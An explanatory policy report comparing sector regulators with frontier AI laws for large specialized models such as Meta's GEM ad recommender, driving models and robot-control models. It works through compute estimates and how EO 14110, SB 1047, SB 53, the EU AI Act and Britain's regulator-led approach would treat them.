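# Sector regulators or a frontier AI law for large specialized AI models

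## Large specialized models and the two ways to regulate them

Large specialized models are AI models that companies train with very large amounts of computing power for one kind of work. Some choose which posts and ads people see on Facebook or Instagram. Others drive cars or control a robot's arms. They run on the same sort of chips as chatbots and often share their basic design, but an ad ranker can't write an essay or fix a program. Chatbots run on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks and which other firms build into many products.

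Governments can leave specialized models to the bodies that already regulate their fields, such as road-safety agencies for cars and online-safety regulators for social media. Or they can bring them under a frontier AI law, which puts duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whatever sector those models are used in. These laws could cover specialized models because they tend to identify models partly by how much computation went into training them. By that measure alone, a large enough ad-ranking or driving model could be comparable to a frontier chatbot.

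### Training compute

A model's behavior depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs fit the data it is shown. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing that total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Their example is a single NVIDIA A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second. Running at full speed for a week, it does about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

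Now suppose a company has 10,000 newer chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and trains one model on them for 30 days. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so assume they reach 40% of their theoretical speed. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the sum is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just over 10^25, the lower of the two main compute thresholds in this debate. Reaching the higher one, 10^26, takes 100,000 chips for the same month, 30,000 chips for a little over three months, or the original 10,000 for about 290 days.

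This estimate depends heavily on assuming 40% utilization, which is fair for a language model but generous for a recommender. *Kunlun* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's ad models, puts utilization at 40–60% for large language models but only 3–15% for the leading kind of recommender it aims to improve. At 10%, the cluster above would need four months rather than one to reach 10^25. Counting a company's chips therefore tends to overstate how much training its recommender gets.

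Companies often don't disclose the total computation used to train a model. Our World in Data's *AI training computation* describes two main ways outsiders can estimate it. They can work from the hardware and how long it ran, as above, or calculate the number of operations from the model's design and training data.

### Content and ad recommenders

A recommender predicts what a person will do with each item and ranks the items accordingly. In Hou and colleagues' formal definition, the model takes a user, an ad and the user's past behavior and returns a single number, the probability of a click. It has to do this quickly. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes ad systems that retrieve and rank thousands of ads within milliseconds.

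One example of a large specialized model is Meta's Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM). Meta trains GEM on ad content and user activity, mainly to transfer what it learns to hundreds of smaller models that serve users directly. Meta (2025) called GEM the industry's largest foundation model for recommendation and credited it with increasing ad conversions (purchases and other actions that advertisers want) by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook Feed in the second quarter of 2025.

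The best hardware figures come from Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026). GEM now trains on "several thousand" latest-generation chips at 20–25% utilization, and its total training FLOP grew fourfold in twelve months. Meta does not give the total there, but a rough bound is possible. If "several thousand" means 5,000 chips, each capable of the 10^15 operations a second used in the worked sum, and utilization is 22.5%, GEM would need a little over three months to reach 10^25 FLOP and nearly three years to reach 10^26. The chip speed is about right, since Meta reports one piece of its training code running at 1,145 trillion operations a second. The number of chips is a guess, and Meta does some of the arithmetic at lower precision, which can double a chip's speed.

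Meta keeps training GEM on new data after the main run, which it notes is unlike the practice with large language models. GEM's total training compute therefore keeps rising, and whether it has passed a threshold depends partly on when one stops counting. If those 5,000 chips trained only GEM for a year, the total would be about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Another year of fourfold growth would bring it above 10^26.

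Counting operations gives a much lower estimate, though for a different run. Kunlun is an ad-model design that, according to PyTorch's *Generalized Dot-Product Attention*, Meta has deployed on GEM. Hou and colleagues report that their full research model uses 154.9 billion operations to make a prediction on one example, and that they trained it on more than 70 billion examples, once each. Learning from an example takes roughly another two times as many operations as making the prediction, so the whole run comes to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, some 300 times below 10^25. A production model can be far larger than a research model, and the gap between the two estimates reflects how little outsiders know about GEM's size.

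Meta has a clear reason to keep going. Hou and colleagues model the return on compute like this:

NE(C) = NE₀ − η · log(C / C₀)

NE is normalized entropy, a measure of prediction error, so lower is better. C is the compute spent, C₀ and NE₀ are the compute and error of a baseline model, and η is how fast the error falls. Each tenfold rise in compute lowers the error by the same amount. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of pattern in another Meta ad model, using 128 NVIDIA H100 chips and 30 billion examples for most runs. It also reports that a 0.02% drop in this error is enough to affect revenue measurably. In these experiments, more compute improved predictions of clicks and purchases, but neither paper tests whether the model gains any other skill.

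### Driving models

A driving model turns images from a car's cameras, sometimes with other sensor data, into steering, braking and acceleration. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the best-known example, drives while a human stays responsible and ready to take over. Wayve, a London company, develops a driving model and offers it to carmakers.

Compute figures are harder to find for this family. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the size of AI models, includes robot arms and hands in its robotics dataset but not cars. It cautions in *Data on AI Models* that its coverage depends on what companies make public, so a missing entry proves very little. A car company with 10,000 modern chips could reach the 10^25 threshold in a month if it used all of them to train one model and kept them as busy as a language-model developer does. Owning that many chips would not show that it had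 done so, because companies also use their clusters for experiments and smaller models.

### Robot-control models

Robot-control models take camera images and an instruction ("put the cup in the sink") and produce movements. A current example is π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence. Most of this work is still in the lab. Epoch AI finds that commercial robots that handle objects work mostly in controlled settings such as warehouses, and that developers rarely show a robot coping with new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining.

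This family has the best public compute figures, and they are small. Epoch AI's *Compute for robotic manipulation* puts π0.5 at 6.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest manipulation models typically use about 1% of the compute of frontier models in other fields. The table compares three manipulation models with Meta's models and three general-purpose ones. All the totals are Epoch AI's estimates except the Kunlun figure, which is calculated above.

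| Model | Developer | Work | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Meta | Ad recommendation | Hardware figures only | Unknown |
| Kunlun research run | Meta | Ad recommendation | About 3 × 10^22 | About 1/300 |
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | Robot control | 6.1 × 10^22 | About 1/160 |
| Helix | Figure AI | Robot control | 8.8 × 10^22 | About 1/110 |
| GR00T-N1.5 | NVIDIA | Robot control | 5.8 × 10^23 | About 1/17 |
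| GPT-4 | OpenAI | General-purpose | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2 times |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | General-purpose | 2.1 × 10^26 | 21 times |
| Grok 4 | xAI | General-purpose | 5.0 × 10^26 | 50 times |

These estimates stop in mid-2025, and robot models have been growing fast. Epoch AI's trend line for the leading manipulation models rises from 5.3 × 10^23 in August 2024 to 2.3 × 10^24 a year later. At the same pace, it would cross 10^25 around August 2026. This extrapolation may be unreliable, because GR00T-N1.5 was well below the line when it came out, and the highest points in the dataset are two systems from 2022 that used PaLM, a Google language model. Epoch AI gives both systems the same figure as PaLM, so nearly all of that compute went into learning language rather than learning to move a robot.

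None of these figures shows a specialized model above 10^25 FLOP, let alone 10^26. GEM may well have passed 10^25. The robot models with published estimates had not as of mid-2025, and it is unclear whether any driving model has. The debate over how a frontier AI law should treat large specialized models is therefore partly about models that may not exist yet.

### Sector regulation and horizontal law

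A sector regulator is a public body whose powers are limited to one field, such as road vehicles, medical devices or online platforms. Under sector regulation of AI, each regulator oversees the AI in its own field. A horizontal law applies one set of rules across all sectors. A frontier AI law is horizontal, but it covers only the few developers whose models are capable enough to qualify.

The policy literature often contrasts horizontal rules with "vertical" ones, but vertical doesn't quite mean sectoral. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, uses the word for separate rules aimed at separate applications of AI. Its main example is China's regulation of recommendation algorithms, which covers one type of algorithm in several sectors. It applies to how platforms spread information, set prices and dispatch delivery drivers.

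Hardly any government uses either approach in pure form. The EU's AI Act is the standard example of a horizontal law, yet it leaves much of the detail to standards bodies, courts and national regulators. China has separate rules, but they share one central registry where developers must file their algorithms. In practice, the dispute is over where to assign each duty and who gets the staff and money.

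### The case for sector regulators

The harm a model does depends on what people use it for. An ad ranker might steer gambling ads toward someone with an addiction, and a driving model might fail to see a cyclist at dusk. A regulator can't learn about either problem from knowing that both models took 10^25 operations to train. Rules written for one use often make no sense for another. China's recommender rules forbid companies to overwork delivery drivers, and its later rules on AI-generated media require consent from people whose faces or voices a system alters. The Carnegie Endowment points out that neither requirement would make sense for the other technology.

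Sector regulators also know their fields. A vehicle-safety agency has spent decades learning to tell crashes that suggest a defect from those that suggest bad luck, and a new AI agency would have to learn this from scratch. The older agency already has powers over the product. If it can order a recall, it can get a dangerous driving model off the road without first defining "frontier model".

On this view, a compute threshold is the wrong tool for specialized models. Its most likely failing is that it would cover models that do not pose the risk the rule was written for. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, accept that some high-compute models may pose minimal concerns. They want regulators to use a threshold only as a first filter for which models to look at, and to use closer tests to determine what a developer must do.

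### The case for a frontier AI law

Few people can analyze a very large model and work out what it might do, and AI companies pay them well. A single body with fifty of these experts could test models properly and lend staff to other agencies, while a dozen agencies with two experts each would all be too thinly staffed to form a team. The Carnegie Endowment, which sees merit in both approaches, warns that sector regulators without enough money and technical help "will be outmatched" by the companies they oversee.

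The two approaches also differ in timing. A sector regulator usually first sees a model inside a product, late in development or after release, when the developer has already made most of the choices that matter. It may never see the most important model. Instagram users, for example, interact with smaller models that GEM helped train, so a regulator that examined only those models would miss the source of much of their behavior. A law based on training compute can impose duties earlier because, as Heim and Koessler note, a developer can estimate compute before training starts. The law can then require the developer to give notice and run tests while there is still time to make changes.

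Some abilities belong to no single sector, and Heim and Koessler give automated hacking as an example. A model that can break into computers threatens hospitals, banks and power companies. A road-safety agency has no reason to test for hacking ability and probably no power to act on what it finds.

This last argument is about general-purpose models, and it applies to specialized ones only if they too have abilities outside their own field. Nothing in Meta's published work on GEM suggests that predicting clicks teaches a model to hack. But the two kinds of model may become harder to tell apart. Meta plans to train GEM on text, images, audio and video, to have it "reason", and to use it to automate work for advertisers. In robotics, the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) describes today's robot models as only weakly tied to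 frontier models, but raises the possibility that future frontier models will control robots directly. Such a robot would still be a product with a safety regulator, but the model controlling it would be general-purpose.

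## Which frontier laws would cover a specialized model

Suppose a company trains an ad recommender with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the higher of the two common thresholds, and runs it inside its own apps in the United States and Europe. The model outputs only the probability of a click, so it can't generate text or images. No company is known to have trained an ad model with this much compute, though Meta's GEM could reach that level in a few years.

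A few words in a frontier AI law's definitions determine whether the law applies to this recommender. Two of the four American and European texts below would have covered it, and the other two do not cover it.

### Compute without a generality test

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to tell the government when they were training very large models, report how they protected the models' parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. The Commerce Department was to decide which models this applied to. Until it did, an interim rule covered "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, which, read literally, includes the recommender.

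The ad company could have argued that its ranker wasn't covered, because the order's reporting duties applied only to developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data, usable "across a wide range of contexts" and good at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. An ad ranker doesn't fit that definition. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, treats the interim rule as a stand-in for the definition, so that the operation count alone determines who must report. Heim and Koessler, by contrast, describe the order as applying to general-purpose models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had to settle the question.

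California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training started. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, assuming a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an NVIDIA H100 chip, which they call optimistic. At that rate, the recommender would cost $140 million to train, so the bill would have covered it.

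The real cost would probably be higher, because recommenders keep chips less busy than language models do. Take a chip capable of 10^15 operations a second and the middle of the 20–25% utilization that Meta reports for GEM:

2 × 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.225) ≈ 8.9 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 247 million chip-hours

247 million × $1.80 ≈ $444 million

The less efficiently a company trains its model, the more likely the model is to exceed the cost floor. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that, for machine-learning chips, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. On that trend, the cost of training the same recommender would fall below $100 million after about one year on the lower cost estimate and four and a half years on the higher one. The model would then be exempt because chips had become cheaper, even though its capabilities had not changed. A cost floor protects small developers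 but does little for a rich company with a narrow model.

An earlier version of SB 1047, from May 2024, covered models above 10^26 operations *or* models likely to match them on benchmarks of "general performance". The second clause was meant to catch efficient models that needed less compute, so it could only widen the bill's scope. If the drafters had written "and", the bill would not have covered the recommender, which can't answer questions on a general benchmark. A regulator could not have added such a requirement later. The final bill would have let a state agency change the compute figures from 2027, but *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the rest of the definition was rigid.

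### Compute with a generality test

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies only to general-purpose models. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can fit into a variety of other systems.

Since few developers could apply those words with confidence, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a rough test. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, notes that the draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it after concluding that its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which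 were a poor guide to the commercial market.

The recommender used 2,000 times this test's compute threshold but produces none of the listed outputs. In the Commission's own examples, a chess or weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP is outside the rules if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. So is a speech-transcription model trained with the same compute, even though it generates text and so meets the rough test. The test is only a first indication, and a model's actual generality decides whether the rules cover it, even when the test suggests otherwise.

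The recommender is not a general-purpose model, so the 10^25 presumption does not apply to it. Above that threshold, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can also designate smaller general-purpose models as carrying systemic risk, and may consider how many users they have. It could not designate the recommender, even if the model chose ads for two billion people.

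Keeping the model in-house would not by itself have exempted it. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the EU market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect people's rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are out of scope. Choosing the ads on a social network looks like an essential internal process, so the recommender is exempt only because it lacks generality.

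That exemption is probably secure, though the Act's text could be used to challenge it. Its preamble describes models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and are trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting parts of its training data, so nobody has to label the examples. A recommender of this size would easily have a billion parameters. Its developer could reply that it learns from clicks, which work as labels even though users don't mean to supply them. This argument doesn't arise under the guidelines' list of outputs, but the guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say.

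The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect in July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, but Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Pressure to change the compute threshold predates these amendments. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note that appears to list a threshold review among the year's priorities. By April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted an update, that tens of models would pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to a change. The threshold appears not to have changed by early October.

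Raising the threshold would not affect the recommender. The Omnibus does affect its owner, because it made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor, under the Act, of AI systems built into very large online platforms. The AI Office could therefore supervise the company's ad system under rules that depend on how the company uses AI, even though the rules for general-purpose models would not cover the model inside it.

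California's second attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but applies it only to a "foundation model", which must be trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. People could argue about whether billions of clicks make a broad data set, but SB 53 doesn't cover a model that returns one probability, because such a model is not designed for general output.

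New York has followed California most closely. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 used SB 1047's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, which would have covered the recommender. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it into line with SB 53. With California's definition, New York's law would also exempt the recommender.

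| Text | Status | Deciding words | Is the recommender covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, interim rule | Revoked in January 2025 | "any model" above 10^26 operations | Yes, read literally |
| SB 1047, final version | Vetoed in 2024 | Above 10^26 operations, at a cost above "one hundred million dollars" | Yes, until computing gets cheaper |
| EU AI Act with the 2025 guidelines | In force | "a wide range of distinct tasks" | No |
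| SB 53 | In force | "designed for generality of output" | No |

Only two of the texts cover the recommender, and neither is in force or under consideration. The objection that current frontier laws would cover ad rankers therefore applies mostly to drafts from 2023 and 2024.

### Compute as a stand-in for risk

The case against compute thresholds applies to more than ad rankers. Legislators care about risk, which they can't measure directly, so they count training operations instead. Heim and Koessler describe three links between compute and risk. More compute goes with lower loss (a measure of a model's prediction errors in training), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk.

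Each link is imprecise. The first rests on scaling laws, which are patterns in past data that may not continue. The second is uneven, because some abilities appear to improve in jumps and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks. The third also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals, banks and governments can cope when something goes wrong.

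Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, published a prominent version of this criticism in 2024. According to Heim and Koessler, she questions whether training compute is a sound proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. One reason is that better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models it was meant to cover. Work done on a model after its main training run can also improve its ability as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

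Heim and Koessler concede most of this, and themselves call compute a "very crude proxy for risk." They reply that critics expect too much of a threshold, which is only a first filter for general-purpose models. Compute suits that job because, unlike a benchmark score, it is easy to count and hard to reduce without making the model worse.

They also argue that a crude measure should trigger only duties that are light and easy to remove. By that standard, the executive order's mistake in covering the recommender would have been minor, because the company would have filed some reports and perhaps answered questions about whether the model could design a virus. SB 1047 would have made the same mistake more serious by requiring the company to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down.

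This argument is a good defense of thresholds for general-purpose models, but a much weaker one for a law that covers "any model", because it assumes that something has already separated general models from narrow ones. Meta's experiments suggest that the link between compute and loss holds well for the recommender, but the capability that improves is predicting clicks. The operation count is therefore some indication of how well the model sells things, but very little indication of the dangers for which legislators chose 10^26.

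Other fields also use simple numbers as a first filter, and they choose numbers that suit the harm. Heim and Koessler point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For an ad recommender, the number of users is a much better trigger than training compute, because a badly designed recommender does more damage when it reaches more people, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

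### A lower line for biology

A narrow model can still be dangerous, and the executive order addressed one kind. Its interim rule set a separate threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, the strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins. That threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. A model that learns patterns in these sequences can help researchers design medicines, but the fear is that it could also help someone design a toxin or a more dangerous virus.

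Heim and Koessler give two conditions for a compute threshold in a narrow field. Scaling laws must hold in that field, so that more compute reliably means more risk, and the threshold must not cover more developers than a regulator can supervise.

Heim and Koessler are unsure whether biology meets either condition, and their answer differs between two kinds of model. Specialized biological tools, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2, do badly on both. There is little research on how these tools scale, and the quality of their data matters much more than it does for general-purpose models. They also need about 100 times less compute, so many more developers can build them. Language models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3, are a better candidate because they can serve many applications, but research on how they scale was also scarce in 2024.

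The second condition is hard to meet because reaching the line costs so little. If 10^26 operations cost $70 million, 10^23 cost about $70,000. A hundred modern chips could do the work in a month at the utilization of a language-model developer. A well-funded university lab could afford that, and a regulator can't easily keep track of every such lab. Still, Heim and Koessler knew of only one model estimated to have crossed the biological line by July 2024, so the immediate workload would have been light. The larger problem was the number of developers able to cross it, which grows as chips get cheaper.

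Among the other specialized models, ad recommenders easily meet the condition about the number of developers, since very few companies could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. They only partly meet the scaling condition, because Meta's papers link more compute to better prediction but not to greater harm.

For driving models, more training compute may even mean less risk. The main danger is that the model makes a mistake, and more training should normally reduce mistakes. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that general-purpose models also become less likely to fail as they grow more accurate and robust, but their greater ability raises the risk of misuse, and nobody yet has the data to say which effect is larger. A model that only drives has far less ability to misuse, so a compute threshold could put the heaviest duties on the safest driving models.

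The generality test also has a drawback in biology. A model that only designs proteins would probably fall outside SB 53, since it is not designed for general output. The EU guidelines exclude models built only for physical systems, and would presumably treat a protein designer the same way. Its developer might have to argue that strings of DNA letters are not "text", which the Commission takes to include computer code. If that failed, the developer could still argue that the model's task is too narrow. The test that exempts the ad ranker therefore also exempts the narrow model that people fear most. The order avoided this by naming biology and setting a separate threshold for it. Even if the value of that threshold is in doubt, naming the dangerous field seems better than hoping a general definition will include it.

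### Regulating the company instead

Another approach is to regulate the companies that build models instead of classifying the models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes placing duties on a company based on something like its yearly spending on AI research and development. Much of what makes frontier AI safe or unsafe depends on what the company does, including how it guards its models and how it uses them before release, and a rule about one model's training run can miss all of that.

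To see what a spending trigger would do to specialized models, suppose it is $1 billion a year. A carmaker with 1,000 AI engineers, each costing $400,000, and 10,000 chips at Heim and Koessler's $1.80 an hour would spend:

1,000 × $400,000 + 10,000 × $1.80 × 8,760 hours ≈ $558 million

The carmaker's total is well below the trigger. If it doubled its staff and tripled its chips, the total would be about $1.27 billion, and the company would be covered even if it had built only a driving model. The ad platform would probably be covered too. At GEM's utilization rate, its final training run alone costs about $444 million, excluding staff and the experiments leading up to the run.

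A trigger based only on AI spending therefore makes over-inclusion worse. It covers a large company that spends heavily on AI even if none of its models is very large, which even the executive order required. Counting only money spent on general-purpose models is the obvious fix, but someone would again need a generality test to decide which models those are. That spending would also be hard to separate, because a company can use the same chips for ads one week and a chatbot the next, and its engineers may work on both.

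SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. It covers developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A carmaker with that much revenue is not covered unless it also develops a model above the compute threshold.

The company-based approach is stronger where one firm builds both general-purpose and specialized models, as Meta does with its ad model, GEM. A regulator that supervised Meta as a company could ask whether work on one kind of model was being used in the other, and could more easily notice if GEM began gaining broader abilities. Under a model-by-model law, the regulator would not see GEM until someone decided it had become general-purpose.

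### What the generality test leaves open

The complaint that compute thresholds cover too many models mostly doesn't apply to a pure recommender, because the generality test excludes it. The developer still has to work out whether its model counts as general-purpose, but this should take an afternoon for a model that outputs one number. The complaint now applies mostly to modest chatbots. When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, 10^25 operations marked the frontier. The largest models are now far past that, and many ordinary general-purpose models are about to cross the EU threshold.

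Those developers can contest their status, but the procedure favors the regulator. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has met or will meet the threshold. It can argue at the same time that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Promising good safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still carries the risk.

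The harder disputes will be about models that are no longer quite narrow, as GEM may become if Meta carries out its plans. Suppose the hypothetical recommender learns to write the ads it ranks. Because it now generates language and uses 2,000 times the compute in the Commission's rough test, it is presumed to fall under the rules. The company would argue that writing ads is one narrow task, and could cite the guidelines' example of a music model that stays outside the rules even though it can sing lyrics. The AI Office could answer that a model able to write persuasive copy for banks, clinics and car dealers must have learned a good deal about all of them.

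Neither the Act nor SB 53 settles how to count tasks. Ranking ads, ranking videos and suggesting friends could be three tasks or one. GEM's role in training smaller models also slightly resembles what the EU describes as fitting into a variety of other systems. The Commission currently judges generality case by case, but has said it may use benchmarks in future.

The two laws also define generality differently. The EU definition depends on what a model is *capable* of, regardless of how the company sells it, while SB 53's depends on what the model is *designed* for. For example, a driving model built from a language model might still be able to answer questions about chemistry, even though its maker only lets it steer. The EU definition fairly clearly covers such a model, subject to a separate rule on who is responsible for a modified model. In California, its maker could argue that SB 53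 doesn't apply because the model was designed to drive. SB 53 gives companies more certainty, but the EU definition is better at covering models with abilities that nobody intended.

Adding a generality test also gives up part of the advantage of a compute threshold. A developer can estimate operations before training begins, but it may not know how general a model is until it has trained and tested it. The Commission's list of outputs helps, since a developer knows in advance whether its model will generate text. But a developer can't use the list to tell whether a model with narrow outputs has picked up broader abilities in training.

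Another problem is that companies classify their own models. A company that judges its model to be narrow has no duty to notify anyone, however large the training run. The AI Office would normally hear about a borderline recommender only if the company considered it borderline, and the company has good reason not to. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has so far relied mainly on technical talks with companies and expects those to continue, with formal powers in reserve. Many of these disputes may therefore be settled in private, leaving no public decision for other companies to follow.

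A simple remedy would be to separate the notice requirement from other duties. Any developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations would send the regulator a short description of what the model takes in, what it produces and why the developer considers it narrow. Only general-purpose models would face testing and safety requirements. The ad company would file a few pages, and the regulator would already know about the model if the company later trained it to write.

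## Britain's reliance on existing regulators, 2023 to 2026

Britain has no frontier AI law, so an ad recommender trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would not face a compute threshold or a generality test. Its owner would answer to whichever regulators already have power over its business. Conservative and Labour governments have both chosen this arrangement, which makes Britain a good test of the case for sector regulators. By November 2026, two parliamentary committees had decided that this arrangement wasn't enough, although some of their reasons apply only to general-purpose models.

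### The 2023 white paper

In March 2023, the Conservative government set out its policy in a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It did not plan to create an AI regulator or pass an AI law. Instead, existing regulators would apply five principles, each in its own field:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
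- contestability and redress

Contestability and redress mean a person can challenge a decision made with AI and get a wrong one corrected. The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to consider them eventually, but first wanted to see how well regulators managed without one.

Suppose an ad recommender shows engineering jobs mostly to men. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces discrimination law in Great Britain, could investigate whether the company broke the Equality Act. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, could ask how the company used people's personal data to choose the ads. Neither regulator would need a legal definition of AI or a count of the computing operations used to train the model.

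This system works less well for a problem that falls between two regulators' remits, or one that each regulator sees only a small part of. To address this, the white paper proposed a central function inside government to monitor how regulators applied the principles, assess risks across the economy and look for gaps. It could advise regulators but could not give them orders.

In February 2024, the government set aside £10 million to build regulators' AI skills. That May, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee agreed with the sectoral approach in its report *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. But the committee considered £10 million clearly too little, especially compared with what leading AI developers earn in Britain, and wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if gaps appeared.

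A rough calculation supports the committee. £10 million split equally among 13 regulators is about £770,000 each. If an AI specialist costs £100,000 a year including overheads, each regulator could employ two or three for three years. Supporters of a central body fear that experts will be spread about this thinly.

### From enforcement to growth

Labour took office in July 2024 and kept the regulators' role but changed its emphasis. *AI regulation in the UK*, a survey of the main regulators by the law firm Bird & Bird, says that the white paper expected regulators to use their enforcement powers, while Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan encourages them to promote AI in their sectors. The firm suggests that foundation models, which cut across every sector, are less of a problem for a regulator whose main job is to promote AI, which is true, but only because that regulator would be trying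 to do less.

In January 2026, the technology and business secretaries asked 19 regulators to publish plans by May and report on their progress every year (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*). The plans were to cover guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, possible releases of anonymized or synthetic data, and sandboxes, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision. The secretaries also asked regulators to make sure that their approval processes suited "dynamic products", which receive updates after approval. This last request matters most for specialized models, because a company can change a driving or diagnostic model soon after a regulator approves it.

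The template letter offered the regulators no new money or legal powers. The recipients, listed in Kendall and Kyle's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, included the ICO and the regulators of medicines, aviation, energy, finance and workplace safety. The letter did not go to the EHRC, the agencies that approve road vehicles, or Ofcom, which regulates online platforms. The ministers said they had chosen sectors where AI has the most potential, and a list based on where AI does the most harm would probably have been different.

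In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the AI minister said the plans should contain "clear, ambitious goals" (Narayan, 2026). At least two of the replies relied heavily on work already under way. Breeden and Woods (2026) replied in April for the Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority, noting that AI had been a focus there for several years. The ICO (2026) published its plan at the end of May, reporting progress on its June 2025 strategy and setting out its work for the next 12 months. Under that strategy, according to Bird & Bird, the ICO is examining how large employers use automated decisions in recruitment and seeking assurances from foundation-model developers about the personal information in their training data. The ICO is therefore applying the same data protection law to both narrow tools and general-purpose models.

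The ICO's earlier audits of AI recruitment tools are some of the best evidence that relying on existing regulators can work. Bird & Bird describes tools that let recruiters filter candidates by protected characteristics, and others that inferred people's gender and ethnicity without a lawful basis. Some had collected millions of profiles from job sites and social media without telling anyone. The ICO made about 300 recommendations without needing a new law, and the audited companies accepted all of them. The audits were voluntary, however, so the companies with the most to hide could have declined.

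### The February 2026 hearing

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, considered whether regulators were equipped for this work. In its notice for the hearing, *JCHR holds two-part session exploring AI and human rights and UK-Mauritius agreement* (2026), the committee said that at least 13 British regulators had responsibilities for AI, but none was dedicated to it, and that the government had committed no significant resources to help them deal with new harms.

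The EHRC, the ICO and Ofcom gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on February 4. In the transcript, *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), all three describe the speed at which AI changes as a challenge. Their other complaints differ, and concern money, skills or legal powers. The Treasury can provide more money, and regulators can hire or borrow skilled people, but only Parliament can give them new powers.

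#### Money

The EHRC has the clearest shortage of money. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said that its budget was set at £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. The budget has stayed there since, apart from a small increase expected in the coming financial year. She described this as a 35% cut. On that figure, the EHRC would now need this much to buy what £17.1 million once did:

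£17.1 million ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ £26.3 million a year

The shortfall of about £9.2 million a year is almost as large as the AI skills fund that the government announced for all regulators combined. The EHRC has meanwhile taken on extra work, such as overseeing gender pay gap reporting. Stephenson added that the government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before its last spending review, but never did so with the EHRC.

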